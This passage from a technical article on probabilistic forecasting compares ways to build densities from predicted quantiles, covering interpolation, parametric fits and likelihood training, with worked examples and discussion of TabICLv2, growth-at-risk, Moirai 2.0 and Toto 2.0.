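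It matters more for the density. Isotonic regression replaces quantiles that are out of order with a flat stretch of the quantile function. *Improving Estimates of Monotone Functions by Rearrangement* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon, 2007) points out that the density is infinite at a value where the quantile function is flat. In the household example, the tie at 3.45 kW puts a tenth of the probability on that one value. The sorted quantiles give a density of 0.1/0.3, or 0.33 per kilowatt, between 3.3 and 3.6 kW, where the true density is a little above 0.4.

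TabICLv2 sorts its predicted quantiles by default and offers isotonic regression as an option. Qu and colleagues warn that sorting can separate values from their original quantile levels and distort the shape of the distribution. They chose sorting because it runs faster on GPUs and because the network's quantiles rarely cross.

### Straight lines and exponential tails

Let q₁, …, q₉₉₉ be the sorted quantiles and τ₁, …, τ₉₉₉ their levels. TabICLv2 makes the quantile function a straight line between neighbouring levels, which amounts to assuming that every value between two neighbouring quantiles is equally likely. For y between qᵢ and qᵢ₊₁, the CDF and density are

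F(y) = τᵢ + (τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ)(y − qᵢ)/(qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ)

f(y) = (τᵢ₊₁ − τᵢ)/(qᵢ₊₁ − qᵢ).

The density in each gap between adjacent quantiles is the probability in the gap divided by its width. This gives a histogram whose bins each hold a probability of 0.001 but differ in width.

This rule can work well with only nine levels. For the household, straight lines between the deciles give a density of 0.249 at 2 kW, where the true value is 0.25. The deciles alone place the probability of a peak above 3.7 kW between 0.1 and 0.2. The straight lines give 0.1436, and the true probability is 0.1444.

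Above the last quantile, the software assumes an exponential tail with scale β:

Q(τ) = q₉₉₉ − β ln((1 − τ)/0.001)

F(y) = 1 − 0.001 · exp(−(y − q₉₉₉)/β)

f(y) = (1 − F(y))/β.

It estimates β as the slope of a least-squares line fitted to the 20 highest quantiles against −ln(1 − τ), then shifts the tail to start at q₉₉₉. The lower tail is a mirror image with its own scale. The pieces give a density at every point and closed formulas for the mean, the variance and the CRPS. The CDF is continuous, but the density generally jumps where two pieces meet.

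With 999 levels, the tail assumption covers only 0.2% of the probability, compared with 20% for deciles. That 0.2% can still matter. Suppose the network predicts all 999 quantiles of the company's monthly losses exactly. If the true tail is exponential, the fit recovers its scale of 20 and the reconstruction above q₉₉₉ matches the true tail. If the true tail is Pareto, the fitted scale is about 36, and the reconstructed probability of a loss above 400 is 1.7 in 100,000, about a sixth of the true 9.8 in 100,000. For a loss above 1,000, the reconstructed probability is about one in a trillion, while the true probability is one in a million.

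Qu and colleagues present the exponential tail as suitable for distributions such as the normal. These distributions have lighter tails than the exponential, so far enough into the tail the formula overstates the risk of extreme outcomes. It would understate that risk for an insurer worried about Pareto-like losses, who would do better with the generalized Pareto tail that Pasche and Engelke used for floods.

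### A distribution with two peaks

Straight lines worked for the household because its density changes slowly. They work less well for an outcome that could go one of two ways, such as a share price after a court ruling. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to come from a normal distribution with mean −2 or one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 0.5. The true density has two peaks of 0.40 and falls to about 0.0003 at zero.

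The deciles are −2.42, −2.13, −1.87, −1.58, 0, 1.58, 1.87, 2.13 and 2.42. They are close together around each peak, where the interpolated density is 0.1/0.253, or 0.395. Only the median lies in the valley between the peaks. A tenth of the probability lies between −1.58 and 0, and the interpolation spreads it evenly, which gives a density of 0.063 at zero, more than 200 times too high. The average density over that gap is correct, but nearly all of the probability lies near −1.58. Interpolation therefore gives a 12.7% chance of an outcome between −1 and 1, when the true chance is 2.3%.

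The table shows the result for other evenly spaced grids, and for a forecaster who has only the quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. All the quantiles are exact.

| Quantile levels | Density at 0 | Density at −2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| 9 deciles | 0.063 | 0.395 |
| 99 levels | 0.010 | 0.399 |
| 999 levels | 0.0018 | 0.399 |
| True density | 0.00027 | 0.399 |

With three levels, the peaks vanish. The 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles are at −2.42 and 2.42 and the median is at zero, so the estimated density is flat between the outer two. With nine levels, both peaks appear. Adding more levels improves the estimate of the valley slowly, because evenly spaced levels place most of the quantiles where most of the probability is. Even TabICLv2's grid would overstate the density at zero almost sevenfold. This error has little effect on probabilities, since the gap next to the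 median contains only a thousandth of the total, but it matters when the density itself is needed, for instance to compute a log score for an outcome of zero.

### Why finer grids give noisier densities

In practice, quantiles are estimates, so a finer grid can make the density worse. Suppose a forecaster has n independent outcomes from one distribution and reads the quantiles off the sorted sample. Applying the true CDF to the outcomes gives values that are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with an average distance of about 1/n between neighbours. Each distance is approximately exponentially distributed, so its standard deviation is about as large as its mean.

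A gap that holds probability p spans about np such distances. Their sum has mean p and, because they are almost independent, a standard deviation of about √(np)/n. The relative error of the gap is therefore

(√(np)/n)/p = 1/√(np).

The estimated density between two adjacent quantiles is the probability between them, p, divided by the width of the gap. Its relative error is about the same as that of the width, as long as the true density is fairly constant across the gap. With 1,000 outcomes, a gap between deciles contains about 100 of them and the error is about 10%. With 99 levels, the error rises to 32%. With 999 levels, each gap spans about one outcome and the error is as large as the density itself. Reducing the error to 10% with 999 levels would take 100,000 outcomes.

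Adding levels does not make the individual quantiles less accurate, but it increases the relative error in the gaps between them. Neighbouring quantiles have almost the same error, and most of it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining error shrinks only with the square root of p, the probability between the two levels, while the gap shrinks in proportion to p.

The best grid is thus a compromise between wide gaps, which blur the density's shape, and narrow ones, which add noise. Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024), in *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, observed this in simulated samples of 100 and 1,000 outcomes. They joined the estimated quantiles with straight lines and tried 4, 19 and 99 levels. Four levels were too few to trace the shape, and 99 gave noisier densities than 19, especially in the smaller samples. Mitchell and colleagues attribute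 the noise mainly to the extreme levels, where data are scarce, but by the formula above the estimate in any gap becomes noisier as the gap narrows.

Noise need not create convincing false peaks. When the true distribution had one peak, Hartigan and Hartigan's test for multiple peaks gave false positives mainly in samples of 25, and these disappeared in samples larger than 50. With at least 19 quantile levels, the test detected true multiple peaks more than 90% of the time even in samples of 25. Because the test compares CDFs, a density can look jagged and still pass as single-peaked.

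The 1/√(np) rule describes quantiles estimated from one sample, so it doesn't apply directly to TabICLv2, which was pretrained on roughly 35 million synthetic data sets and produces all 999 quantiles from the same network. Errors at neighbouring levels can therefore be much more strongly correlated than in a sample, and the estimates can reflect distribution shapes that were common in the training data. A table of 1,000 rows may yield a smooth density from 999 levels, but that smoothness comes partly from the training data, and the distribution in the user's table may not have one of those common shapes.

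Qu and colleagues tested the reconstruction on four artificial problems with known distributions. The noise was constant in the first problem and grew with the distance of x from zero in the second. The third had a sudden step in the outcome, and in the fourth, a tenth of the noise came from a normal distribution four times as wide as the rest. The predicted densities looked close to the true ones when plotted. This is encouraging evidence that a network can avoid the noise from sample gaps, but the comparison was only visual, and the true distribution had a single peak at any given x.

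The training loss does little to keep the gaps between quantiles regular. The slope of the expected pinball loss is F(q) − τ, so a small error e in a quantile raises the loss by about f(q)e²/2. At a peak of the two-peaked distribution, where the density is 0.4, neighbouring quantiles on TabICLv2's grid are about 0.0025 apart. Moving one of them by half that distance doubles the density on one side and cuts it by a third on the other. This raises the expected loss at that level from 0.60 by only 0.0000003. Any smoothness in the density must therefore come almost entirely from the network and its training data.

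### Fitting a named distribution

Economists often have only a few hundred observations, too few to estimate hundreds of quantiles, so they commonly estimate a few and fit a standard distribution to them. *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019) did this for US GDP growth, using current growth and an index of financial conditions that combines 105 measures of financial activity as predictors. Policy institutions, including the International Monetary Fund, have since adopted the method to monitor what they call growth-at-risk.

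The method starts with quantile regressions at levels 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95. Adrian and colleagues argue that such estimates are hard to convert directly into a density because of approximation error and noise, so they smooth them with a skewed t-distribution. Its density, with z = (y − μ)/σ, is

f(y) = (2/σ) · t(z; ν) · T(αz√((ν + 1)/(ν + z²)); ν + 1),

where t and T are the density and CDF of Student's t-distribution. The four parameters control the location (μ), scale (σ), skewness (α) and heaviness of the tails (ν). With α = 0 this is an ordinary t-distribution, and as ν goes to infinity that becomes a normal distribution. For each quarter, the method chooses the parameters that minimize

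Σ (Q̂(τ) − Q(τ; μ, σ, α, ν))²

over the four levels, where Q̂ is the estimated quantile and Q the quantile of the skewed t. There are as many parameters as quantiles, so a close fit is often possible. In the three quarters that Adrian and colleagues plot, one of them at the end of 2008, the fitted distribution passes through all four.

Their main finding was that the lower quantiles of future growth fall when financial conditions tighten, while the upper ones barely move. This result is already visible in the quantile regressions, without the skewed t. The choice of a skewed t does affect the shape of the density between the quantiles, because a skewed t has only one peak.

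In the two-peaked example, the quantiles at the four levels are −2.64, −2, 2 and 2.64. No skewed t can match them, and the closest one is in effect a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.80. Its density reaches its maximum of 0.22 at zero, where the true density is lowest between the two peaks. Joining the four quantiles with straight lines gives a density of 0.31 near each peak and 0.125 between the peaks. Fitting the skewed t therefore removed evidence of two peaks that the quantiles contained. A careful forecaster would notice the poor fit here, since the fitted quartiles are about −1.2 and 1.2 instead of −2 and 2. But a good fit at four levels would not have ruled out further peaks between those quantiles.

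Mitchell and colleagues proposed sorting the quantiles to remove crossings and joining them with straight lines, instead of fitting a skewed t. Beyond the outermost quantiles, they attached the tail of a normal distribution, with its mean and variance chosen to match the last two quantiles on that side. They compared the methods on five known distributions, using 19 levels for the straight lines and the original four for the skewed t. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the expected loss in log score from using the fitted density instead of the true one.

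| True distribution | Straight lines, 100 outcomes | Skewed t, 100 outcomes | Straight lines, 1,000 outcomes | Skewed t, 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skewed to the left | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Skewed, heavy tails | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Two peaks | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Three peaks | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the density had one peak, the skewed t did about as well as linear interpolation. When it had more, the skewed t did much worse, and ten times as much data did not help. Adding quantile levels also made little difference, because the error came from the assumed shape.

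Mitchell and colleagues then returned to the US growth data and the same two predictors. With 19 quantile levels joined by straight lines, the densities for 2008 had several peaks, whereas the skewed t had given one peak and a long left tail. Across the whole period, tests rejected a single peak far more often when the model included financial conditions, particularly in recessions. A long left tail suggests a continuous range of worse and worse outcomes, whereas separate peaks suggest that the economy could settle into one of several distinct states.

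The evidence for separate peaks in GDP growth is weaker than in the simulations, where the true shape was known. The peaks were less pronounced in forecasts that used only past data. Mitchell and colleagues also caution that the peaks may reflect the choice of predictors. When they added more predictors, the densities in recessions looked somewhat more symmetric, although signs of several peaks remained. The two methods gave very similar estimates of the average outcome in the worst 5% of cases, so a central bank interested only in that number would have lost little by using the skewed t.

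Four quantiles that stop at 0.05 and 0.95, however, provide little information about finer details of the tails, so estimates of skewness and kurtosis depend heavily on the fitted value of ν. The original code evaluated the skewed t only for growth rates between −15% and 10%. When Mitchell and colleagues removed that limit, these estimates became far more extreme. Using straight lines with normal tails avoids the extreme estimates, but only by assuming light tails.

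Both approaches remain in use. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) describes mapping quantiles onto parametric distributions as a continuing line of research, and the work of Mitchell and colleagues as a refinement.

Quantile-parameterized distributions, which Thomas Keelin and Bradford Powley introduced in 2011, offer a smooth curve that passes exactly through the given quantiles. They write the quantile function as a weighted sum of fixed functions of τ, for example

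Q(τ) = a₁ + a₂z(τ) + a₃τz(τ) + a₄τ,

where z(τ) is the standard normal quantile. Four quantiles give four linear equations for the four weights, so there is no need for the numerical search that the skewed t requires, and the density follows as 1/Q′(τ). But the solution is not always a valid distribution. For the four quantiles of the two-peaked example, a₃ is zero and a₂ is about −2.2, which makes Q fall without limit as τ approaches 1. The forecaster would have to add terms or choose another family.

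## Pinball loss and maximum likelihood

The third complaint of Arpogaus and colleagues was that quantile regression does not fit maximum-likelihood training. Many other standard statistical tools, including tests that compare two models, criteria for choosing among several, and Bayesian inference, also start from the density that a model assigns to the data. Quantile regression can use these tools by assuming a density whose likelihood matches the pinball loss, but that density describes the data poorly.

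### A density that matches the loss

The borrowed density is the asymmetric Laplace density. For a level τ, a location q and a scale σ, it is

f(y) = (τ(1 − τ)/σ) · exp(−ρ_τ(y − q)/σ).

It has a sharp peak at q and decays exponentially on both sides, at rate τ/σ above the peak and (1 − τ)/σ below it. A probability of τ lies below q, so q is the τ-quantile. The log score is

−log f(y) = ρ_τ(y − q)/σ + log σ − log(τ(1 − τ)).

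If σ is fixed, the last two terms are constants, so the q that minimizes the total pinball loss also maximizes the likelihood. The same holds when q is a linear function of predictors (*Robust Interpolated Quantile Estimators*, 2026). Similarly, least squares is maximum likelihood for normal errors with a fixed variance.

The equivalence holds at one level at a time, and each level implies a different distribution. At a given level, the best-fitting σ is the average pinball loss. For the household whose peak demand has the CDF y²/16, this σ is 0.39 at the median and 0.12 at level 0.9.

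| Quantity | True distribution | Laplace for τ = 0.5 | Laplace for τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median (kW) | 2.83 | 2.83 | 3.07 |
| 0.9 quantile (kW) | 3.79 | 4.09 | 3.79 |
| Chance of a peak above 4 kW | 0 | 11% | 2.2% |
| Chance of a peak below 0 kW | 0 | 1.3% | 4.1% |

Each asymmetric Laplace distribution gives the correct value for the quantile it was fitted to, but not for the other. Ji, Lee and Rabe-Hesketh (2024), in *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data*, explain that the data cannot have come from such a distribution because its shape depends on which quantile the analyst chooses to estimate. It is skewed to the right for levels below 0.5 and to the left for levels above 0.5.

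Multiplying the densities for several levels does not produce a forecast either. For levels 0.1 and 0.9 with the same σ, the two exponents change at equal and opposite rates between the quantiles, so the product is flat there and has an exponential tail of scale σ on each side. Rescaling the product to have area 1 gives each tail probability σ/(w + 2σ), where w is the distance between the quantiles. For the household, w is 2.53 kW, so with σ = 1 kW about 22% of the probability lies below the supposed 0.1 quantile. The rescaling factor also depends on the two quantiles, so maximizing the rescaled likelihood generally does not minimize the pinball loss.

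### Tests, model selection and Bayesian intervals

Maximizing the asymmetric Laplace likelihood gives the right quantile, but the likelihood's value depends on an arbitrary scale σ. Suppose a forecaster adds temperature to a model of the household's 0.9 quantile, and the total pinball loss falls by 0.3 kW. In a standard likelihood-ratio test, the predictor is significant at the 5% level if twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 3.84. Here, twice the gain is 2 × 0.3/σ, which is 0.6 for σ = 1 and 4.9 for the best-fitting σ of 0.12.

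Koenker and Machado proposed a correction in 1999. As SAS's *The QUANTSELECT Procedure* explains, their statistic replaces σ with τ(1 − τ)s, where s is 1 divided by the density at the quantile. In the example this gives 3.2, so temperature is not significant. The correction requires estimating the density, which quantile regression was supposed to avoid, and, as EViews' *User's Guide* notes, s must be the same for all values of the predictors. SAS warns that real data often break the test's assumptions and suggests using the test's thresholds only to compare the importance of candidate predictors.

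Information criteria raise a similar problem. They add a penalty for each fitted parameter to a measure of fit. In *Modeling and evaluating conditional quantile dynamics in VaR forecasts* (2023), which forecasts financial losses, the criteria take the form

2T log(average pinball loss) + penalty,

where T is the number of observations. For k parameters, the penalty is 2k in the Akaike criterion (AIC) and k log T in the Bayesian one (BIC). The AIC penalty assumes that a useless predictor raises twice the log-likelihood by 1 on average. For the household's 0.9 quantile, the average gain is τ(1 − τ)s/σ, or 1.5, so the AIC is too lenient. The BIC is less sensitive to such a constant factor, because its penalty per parameter grows with the sample. *Quantile Vector Autoregression without Crossing* (2026) proves that a BIC-type criterion built on pinball loss is consistent, meaning that it selects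 the right coefficients with probability approaching 1 as the data grow. Model selection can therefore work without a believable likelihood.

Bayesian inference multiplies a prior distribution by a likelihood, and most Bayesian quantile regression has used the asymmetric Laplace since Yu and Moyeed proposed it in 2001. The resulting posterior distribution concentrates on the true quantile as the data grow, but its width is generally wrong. For a single quantile with no predictors and a density f at that quantile, the two variances in large samples are

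posterior variance = σ/(nf)

sampling variance of the estimate = τ(1 − τ)/(nf²).

They agree only if σ = τ(1 − τ)/f. With 1,000 observations of the household's peak, the estimated 0.9 quantile has a true standard error of 0.020 kW, but the posterior standard deviation is 0.046 kW if σ = 1. If the analyst records the same data in watts and keeps σ = 1, the posterior standard deviation becomes 1.5 watts, while the true standard error is 20 watts. Changing the units therefore turns an interval more than twice as wide as it should be into one about 14 times too narrow. Using the best-fitting σ helps, but a 95% interval would still contain the true quantile only about 89% of the time.

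Sriram (2015), in *A Sandwich Likelihood Correction for Bayesian Quantile Regression*, and Yang and colleagues (2016) proposed similar corrections. In a model without predictors, the correction replaces the posterior variance v with τ(1 − τ)nv²/σ². Substituting v = σ/(nf) cancels σ and gives the sampling variance. In Sriram's simulations with 2,000 observations, uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true coefficient between 57% and 100% of the time, compared with between 92% and 97% for corrected intervals.

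The cancellation is exact only in large samples. Ji and colleagues found that with 200 observations, the Yang correction made some standard errors more than 50% too large. They recommend the infinitesimal jackknife, which estimates how far the posterior mean would move if each observation counted slightly more. Its standard errors were accurate for every σ from 0.1 to 10. However, intervals for extreme quantiles were poor when σ was large, because the posterior mean was biased.

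Another option is to tune σ until the intervals have the right coverage. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) does this by searching a grid of 30 values. *Laplace Approximations for Mixed-Effects and Gaussian Process Quantile Regression* (2026) reports that, in its setting, σ is hard to choose reliably from the data. When the model has several coefficients, a single σ generally cannot correct all their variances at once.

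Ji and colleagues say that applied researchers still widely use the uncorrected intervals, which the R package brms and the statistics program Stata produce. This is a serious problem for a study that reports how strongly income affects food spending at the 0.75 quantile. It matters much less for forecasting, because these intervals describe uncertainty about a fitted quantile, while a forecast describes uncertainty about the outcome. A network that outputs nine quantiles also doesn't usually attach an interval to each.

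### Likelihood is optional, and sometimes available

Minimizing the expected pinball loss gives the correct quantile whatever the distribution of the data, so using the loss does not require assuming a Laplace distribution. Maximum likelihood can be more efficient, giving more precise estimates from the same amount of data, if the assumed distribution is correct.

Bayesian inference can also start from a loss instead of a likelihood. *Generative Regression with IQ-BART* (2025) describes an approach that multiplies the prior by exp(−η × total pinball loss) and makes inferences directly about the value that minimizes the expected loss, without assuming that the data follow a Laplace distribution. But the learning rate η plays the same role as 1/σ, as *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes, so the analyst still has to calibrate it.

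The complaint is also too broad, because it does not apply to a quantile function defined at every level. Such a function has the density 1/Q′(F(y)), so its log score is

−log f(y) = log Q′(F(y)).

*Joint estimation of quantile planes over arbitrary predictor spaces* (2015) uses this formula to fit all quantile levels together. For each observation, the software must find the level at which the quantile function equals the outcome. It could evaluate the likelihood 1,000 times in two seconds with 1,000 observations and seven predictors.

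A finite grid of quantiles has a likelihood once a rule specifies the distribution between and beyond them. Feng, Chen and He (2015), in *Bayesian quantile regression with approximate likelihood*, joined the quantiles with straight lines, as TabICLv2 does, and attached half of a normal distribution at each end. In their simulations, fitting the quantiles jointly had a clear advantage for quantities that depend on two or more quantiles, such as the difference between the 0.75 quantile and the median.

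### Maximizing the interpolated likelihood

A forecaster could train a network on this likelihood instead of the pinball loss, but the fitted values would no longer be reliable quantiles. Hjort (2026), in *Unlikely likelihoods*, studied the simplest case, a density on [0, 1] made of two flat boxes, each with probability one half. The only parameter is the boundary between them, which should be the median. If the true density has this shape, the error of the maximum likelihood estimate shrinks like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n. Otherwise, the estimate generally converges to a value other than the median.

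For the household, whose density rises linearly between 0 and 4 kW, the estimated boundary converges to 2.71 kW. The true median is 2.83 kW, and only 45.8% of peaks fall below 2.71 kW. Maximizing the likelihood gives the two-box histogram that best matches the density, whereas minimizing the pinball loss would give the median.

With three or more boxes, the likelihood has no maximum. If two neighbouring quantiles close in on a single observation, the probability between them stays fixed while the gap shrinks, so the density at that observation grows without limit. Suppose neighbouring quantiles are a distance h apart, with probability p in each gap, and one gap narrows to a width w around one of n observations. That observation's log density rises by log(h/w). The two adjacent gaps each have to widen by half to cover the space left behind, but this lowers the total log-likelihood by only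 about 3np log 1.5, or 1.2np, however small w becomes.

Whether this happens in practice depends on np, the expected number of observations per gap. With deciles and 1,000 observations from one distribution, np is 100, and the gap would have to shrink by a factor of about 10⁵³ before the likelihood improved, which is far beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic. With 999 levels, np is about 1, and narrowing the gap to less than 30% of its original width improves the likelihood. A flexible neural network can have the same problem with only nine levels, because its quantiles vary with the input and most inputs occur only once in the training data.

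A forecaster can prevent the collapse by setting a minimum gap. Averaging over a posterior distribution, as Feng and colleagues do, also makes it less likely, because a very narrow gap contains the observation only if the gap is almost exactly in the right place.

Outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles cause a different failure. If the interpolation stops at levels 0.1 and 0.9, the density outside them is zero and the log score there is infinite. Even when both quantiles are correct, a fifth of outcomes fall outside them on average, so the chance that 20 independent outcomes all have finite scores is only about 1%. Maximizing the likelihood would move the two quantiles outward until they enclosed every training observation, and they would no longer be the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles. Adding tails avoids the infinite score, but the fit then depends on their shape. With a normal tail, an outcome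 ten standard deviations beyond the last quantile adds 50 to the log score. The pinball loss can be computed without a tail and grows only in proportion to the distance.

### What one outlier does to training

Likelihood training has its own costs, which are easiest to see in a network that outputs the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a normal distribution. Up to a constant, its log score is

log σ + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

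Training adjusts a network's weights against the gradient of the loss, so a negative gradient with respect to an output raises that output. With z = (y − μ)/σ, the gradient of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood is −z/σ with respect to μ and 1 − z² with respect to log σ. The gradient of the pinball loss with respect to the forecast quantile is −τ if the outcome is above the forecast and 1 − τ if it is below. The table uses a standard normal forecast, whose median is 0 and whose 0.9 quantile is 1.28.

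| Outcome | Normal: mean | Normal: log σ | Pinball: median | Pinball: 0.9 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| 10 | −10 | −99 | −0.5 | −0.9 |

An outcome ten standard deviations from the predicted mean has the same effect on the pinball gradients as one two standard deviations away. Under the normal likelihood, the gradient with respect to log σ is 33 times as large for the farther outcome. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that training consequently raises the predicted variance when the model's error is large.

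A single outlier can distort the whole forecast when a normal distribution is fitted by maximum likelihood. Suppose 99 outcomes closely follow a standard normal distribution and the hundredth is 10. The maximum likelihood fit raises the standard deviation from 1 to about 1.41 and the 0.9 quantile from 1.28 to about 1.90. Fitting the 0.9 quantile by pinball loss moves it by about 0.05. The smaller change is better if the outlier is a faulty reading, but neither fit makes good use of a genuine one.

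Much of this sensitivity comes from the normal distribution rather than from maximum likelihood. A Student's t-distribution with ν degrees of freedom and scale 1 has a location gradient of −(ν + 1)z/(ν + z²), which shrinks again for distant outcomes. With ν = 5 and an outcome at 10, the location gradient is −0.57, close to the pinball gradient for the median. The gradient for the logarithm of the scale is −4.7, compared with −99 for the normal distribution.

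Small variances also cause problems. Halving σ makes the mean's gradient four times as large for the same error. If the network fits a training outcome exactly, its log score falls without limit as σ approaches zero, just as it does when two quantiles close in on an observation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) says that training the mean and variance together is known to be unstable. In its experiments, the predicted variance also collapsed for inputs far from the training data. When the network output μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²) instead, training was much more stable and the variance stayed fairly constant away from the data, although training took more steps. The instability therefore depends partly on how the network represents the distribution, so developers can reduce it while still predicting a full density.

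### Why Moirai and Toto changed to quantiles

Two recent forecasting networks nevertheless replaced densities with quantiles. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, November 2025) describes the second version of a time-series foundation model from Salesforce. The first version was trained by maximum likelihood to output the parameters of a mixture of distributions, and it usually drew 100 samples per time step to make a forecast. The second version outputs the nine deciles instead. Liu and colleagues argue that likelihood training can suffer from variance collapse, variance explosion or unstable gradients when there are outliers. They add that the mixture complicated the model and worked less well in practice, and that pinball loss directly trains the quantiles users need, such as the 0.9 quantile for capacity planning.

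They changed the model in steps and measured its accuracy on GIFT-Eval after each one. Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) measures the accuracy of point forecasts. The table gives both scores for the first four changes, relative to a simple seasonal forecast. Lower values are better.

| Change | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Predict each stretch of a series from earlier ones | 0.946 → 0.929 | 0.650 → 0.647 |
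| New training data | 0.929 → 0.850 | 0.647 → 0.580 |
| Pinball loss instead of likelihood | 0.850 → 0.744 | 0.580 → 0.553 |
| Carry several quantiles forward when forecasting | 0.744 → 0.736 | 0.553 → 0.533 |

The third step kept the data and the main network the same, so it isolates the effect of switching to quantiles. This switch brought the largest improvement in MASE, while the new data brought the largest in CRPS. The paper's abstract credits most of the gains to the first and fourth changes, but the table does not support this. The improvement from quantiles was substantial, but the experiment did not test the proposed reasons for it, and Liu and colleagues report no measurements of gradients or collapsing variances. The switch also replaced random samples with direct quantile forecasts and aligned training more closely with the CRPS, and either could have contributed.

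Datadog made the change in Toto 2.0, released in June 2026, because of numerical problems with the first Toto, which used a mixture of Student's t-distributions. Khwaja and colleagues say that the mixture worked well at the model's original size but became numerically unstable in larger models, when values inside the network were large. It also diverged when predictions approached zero, which they attribute to a variance term in its normalization. These problems differ from the outlier sensitivity of a normal distribution, since a Student's t-distribution already limits the effect of outliers.

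Khwaja and colleagues did not compare the two output heads with everything else unchanged. Toto 2.0 also has a new optimizer, training data and input masking method, among other changes. The developers' report that their mixture failed during training is reliable, but Toto 2.0's better accuracy does not show how much the quantiles contributed, or whether a more careful implementation of the mixture would have worked.

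Pinball loss also makes it harder to choose a step size when updating the network's weights. As Khwaja and colleagues point out, the gradient at each quantile shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, but not by how much, so the optimizer has to infer a suitable step size from past gradients. AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts the step for each weight according to how variable its gradients have been. Khwaja and colleagues suggest that this mechanism has a limited range when the gradients don't show the size of the error.

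Muon, a newer optimizer, treats a layer's updates as a matrix and makes their strength more even across directions, but it drops AdamW's adjustment for variability. NorMuon, which Toto 2.0 uses for most of its weights, restores a similar adjustment for each neuron. This explanation is plausible, but Khwaja and colleagues only suggest it and publish no accuracy figures comparing the optimizers under pinball loss.

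Together, the gradients of the nine quantiles do carry some information about distance. If k of the quantiles are above the outcome, the gradients sum to k − 4.5. A weight that moves all nine together therefore gets a gradient that is larger in magnitude the further the outcome is from the median, until the outcome passes the outermost quantile. Averaged over many outcomes, the gradient at each level is F(q) − τ, which shrinks smoothly as the forecast improves.

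Moirai 2.0, a quantile network, trained successfully with AdamW, but its larger versions were less accurate. Its CRPS rose from 0.516 with 11 million parameters to 0.530 with 305 million, whereas Toto 2.0 generally improved with size. Liu and colleagues suspect that their larger models needed more training data. The two projects differ in too many ways to tell whether the optimizer mattered, but Moirai's results show that switching to quantiles is not enough to make larger models more accurate.

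## Parametric, mixture and binned densities

Moirai and Toto switched from densities to quantiles, but many other models still output a complete density and train on its likelihood. The network can predict the parameters of one named distribution, mix several distributions, or assign a probability to each of many bins.

### One named distribution

Suppose a forecaster assumes that the outcome is normal, with a mean and standard deviation that depend on the inputs. The network takes x and outputs two numbers, a and b. The first is the mean, μ. The second may be negative, so the network passes it through a function that returns only positive values, such as σ = log(1 + e^b). Training minimizes the average log score, and every quantile and probability then follows from a formula:

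Q(τ) = μ + σz(τ)

P(Y > y) = 1 − Φ((y − μ)/σ),

where Φ is the standard normal CDF and z(τ) its inverse.

Statisticians call this approach distributional regression when they use regression formulas instead of a network. DeepAR, a recurrent network that Amazon researchers introduced in 2017, popularized the approach in machine learning. It outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution for continuous series, and the two parameters of a negative binomial distribution for counts such as daily sales.

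A parametric forecast has the right shape only if the chosen family of distributions does. The household's peak demand has mean 2.67 kW and standard deviation 0.94 kW, and a normal distribution with these values puts the 0.9 quantile at 3.87 kW instead of 3.79 kW. It also gives a 7.9% chance of a peak above 4 kW, although the peak cannot exceed 4 kW. Both errors come from the choice of family, so more data would not correct them.

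A Student's t-distribution adds a third output, the degrees of freedom ν, which controls how heavy the tails are. Far from the center, the chance of exceeding y falls like y^(−ν), so with ν = 5 the tail shrinks at the same rate as the Pareto tail in the company-loss example. But the network has to learn ν mostly from rare outcomes, and the distribution is still symmetric with a single peak.

### Precision and bias

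A correct family makes better use of the data, because every observation helps to estimate every quantile. For n independent normal outcomes, the estimated mean has variance σ²/n and the estimated standard deviation has variance of about σ²/(2n). The two estimates are independent, so the fitted quantile μ̂ + σ̂z has variance

(σ²/n)(1 + z²/2).

Without predictors, quantile regression returns the sample quantile, whose variance is about τ(1 − τ)/(nf²), where f is the density at the quantile. The sample quantile's relative efficiency is the variance of the parametric estimate divided by this variance. The table gives standard errors for 1,000 outcomes with σ = 1.

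| Level | Sample quantile | Fitted normal | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.032 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 53% |
| 0.99 | 0.118 | 0.061 | 27% |

At level 0.99, the sample quantile therefore needs almost four times as many observations to be as precise as the fitted normal.

Suppose the outcomes follow a Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to have standard deviation 1. With unlimited data, the fitted normal has the correct mean and standard deviation but the wrong quantiles.

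| Level | True quantile | Fitted normal | Actual chance of exceeding the fitted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.4% |
| 0.99 | 2.61 | 2.33 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 4.57 | 3.09 | 0.52% |

The fitted 0.95 quantile is slightly too high, but outcomes exceed the fitted 0.999 quantile five times as often as they should. A forecaster who checked only the 90% or 95% intervals could easily miss the error in the tail.

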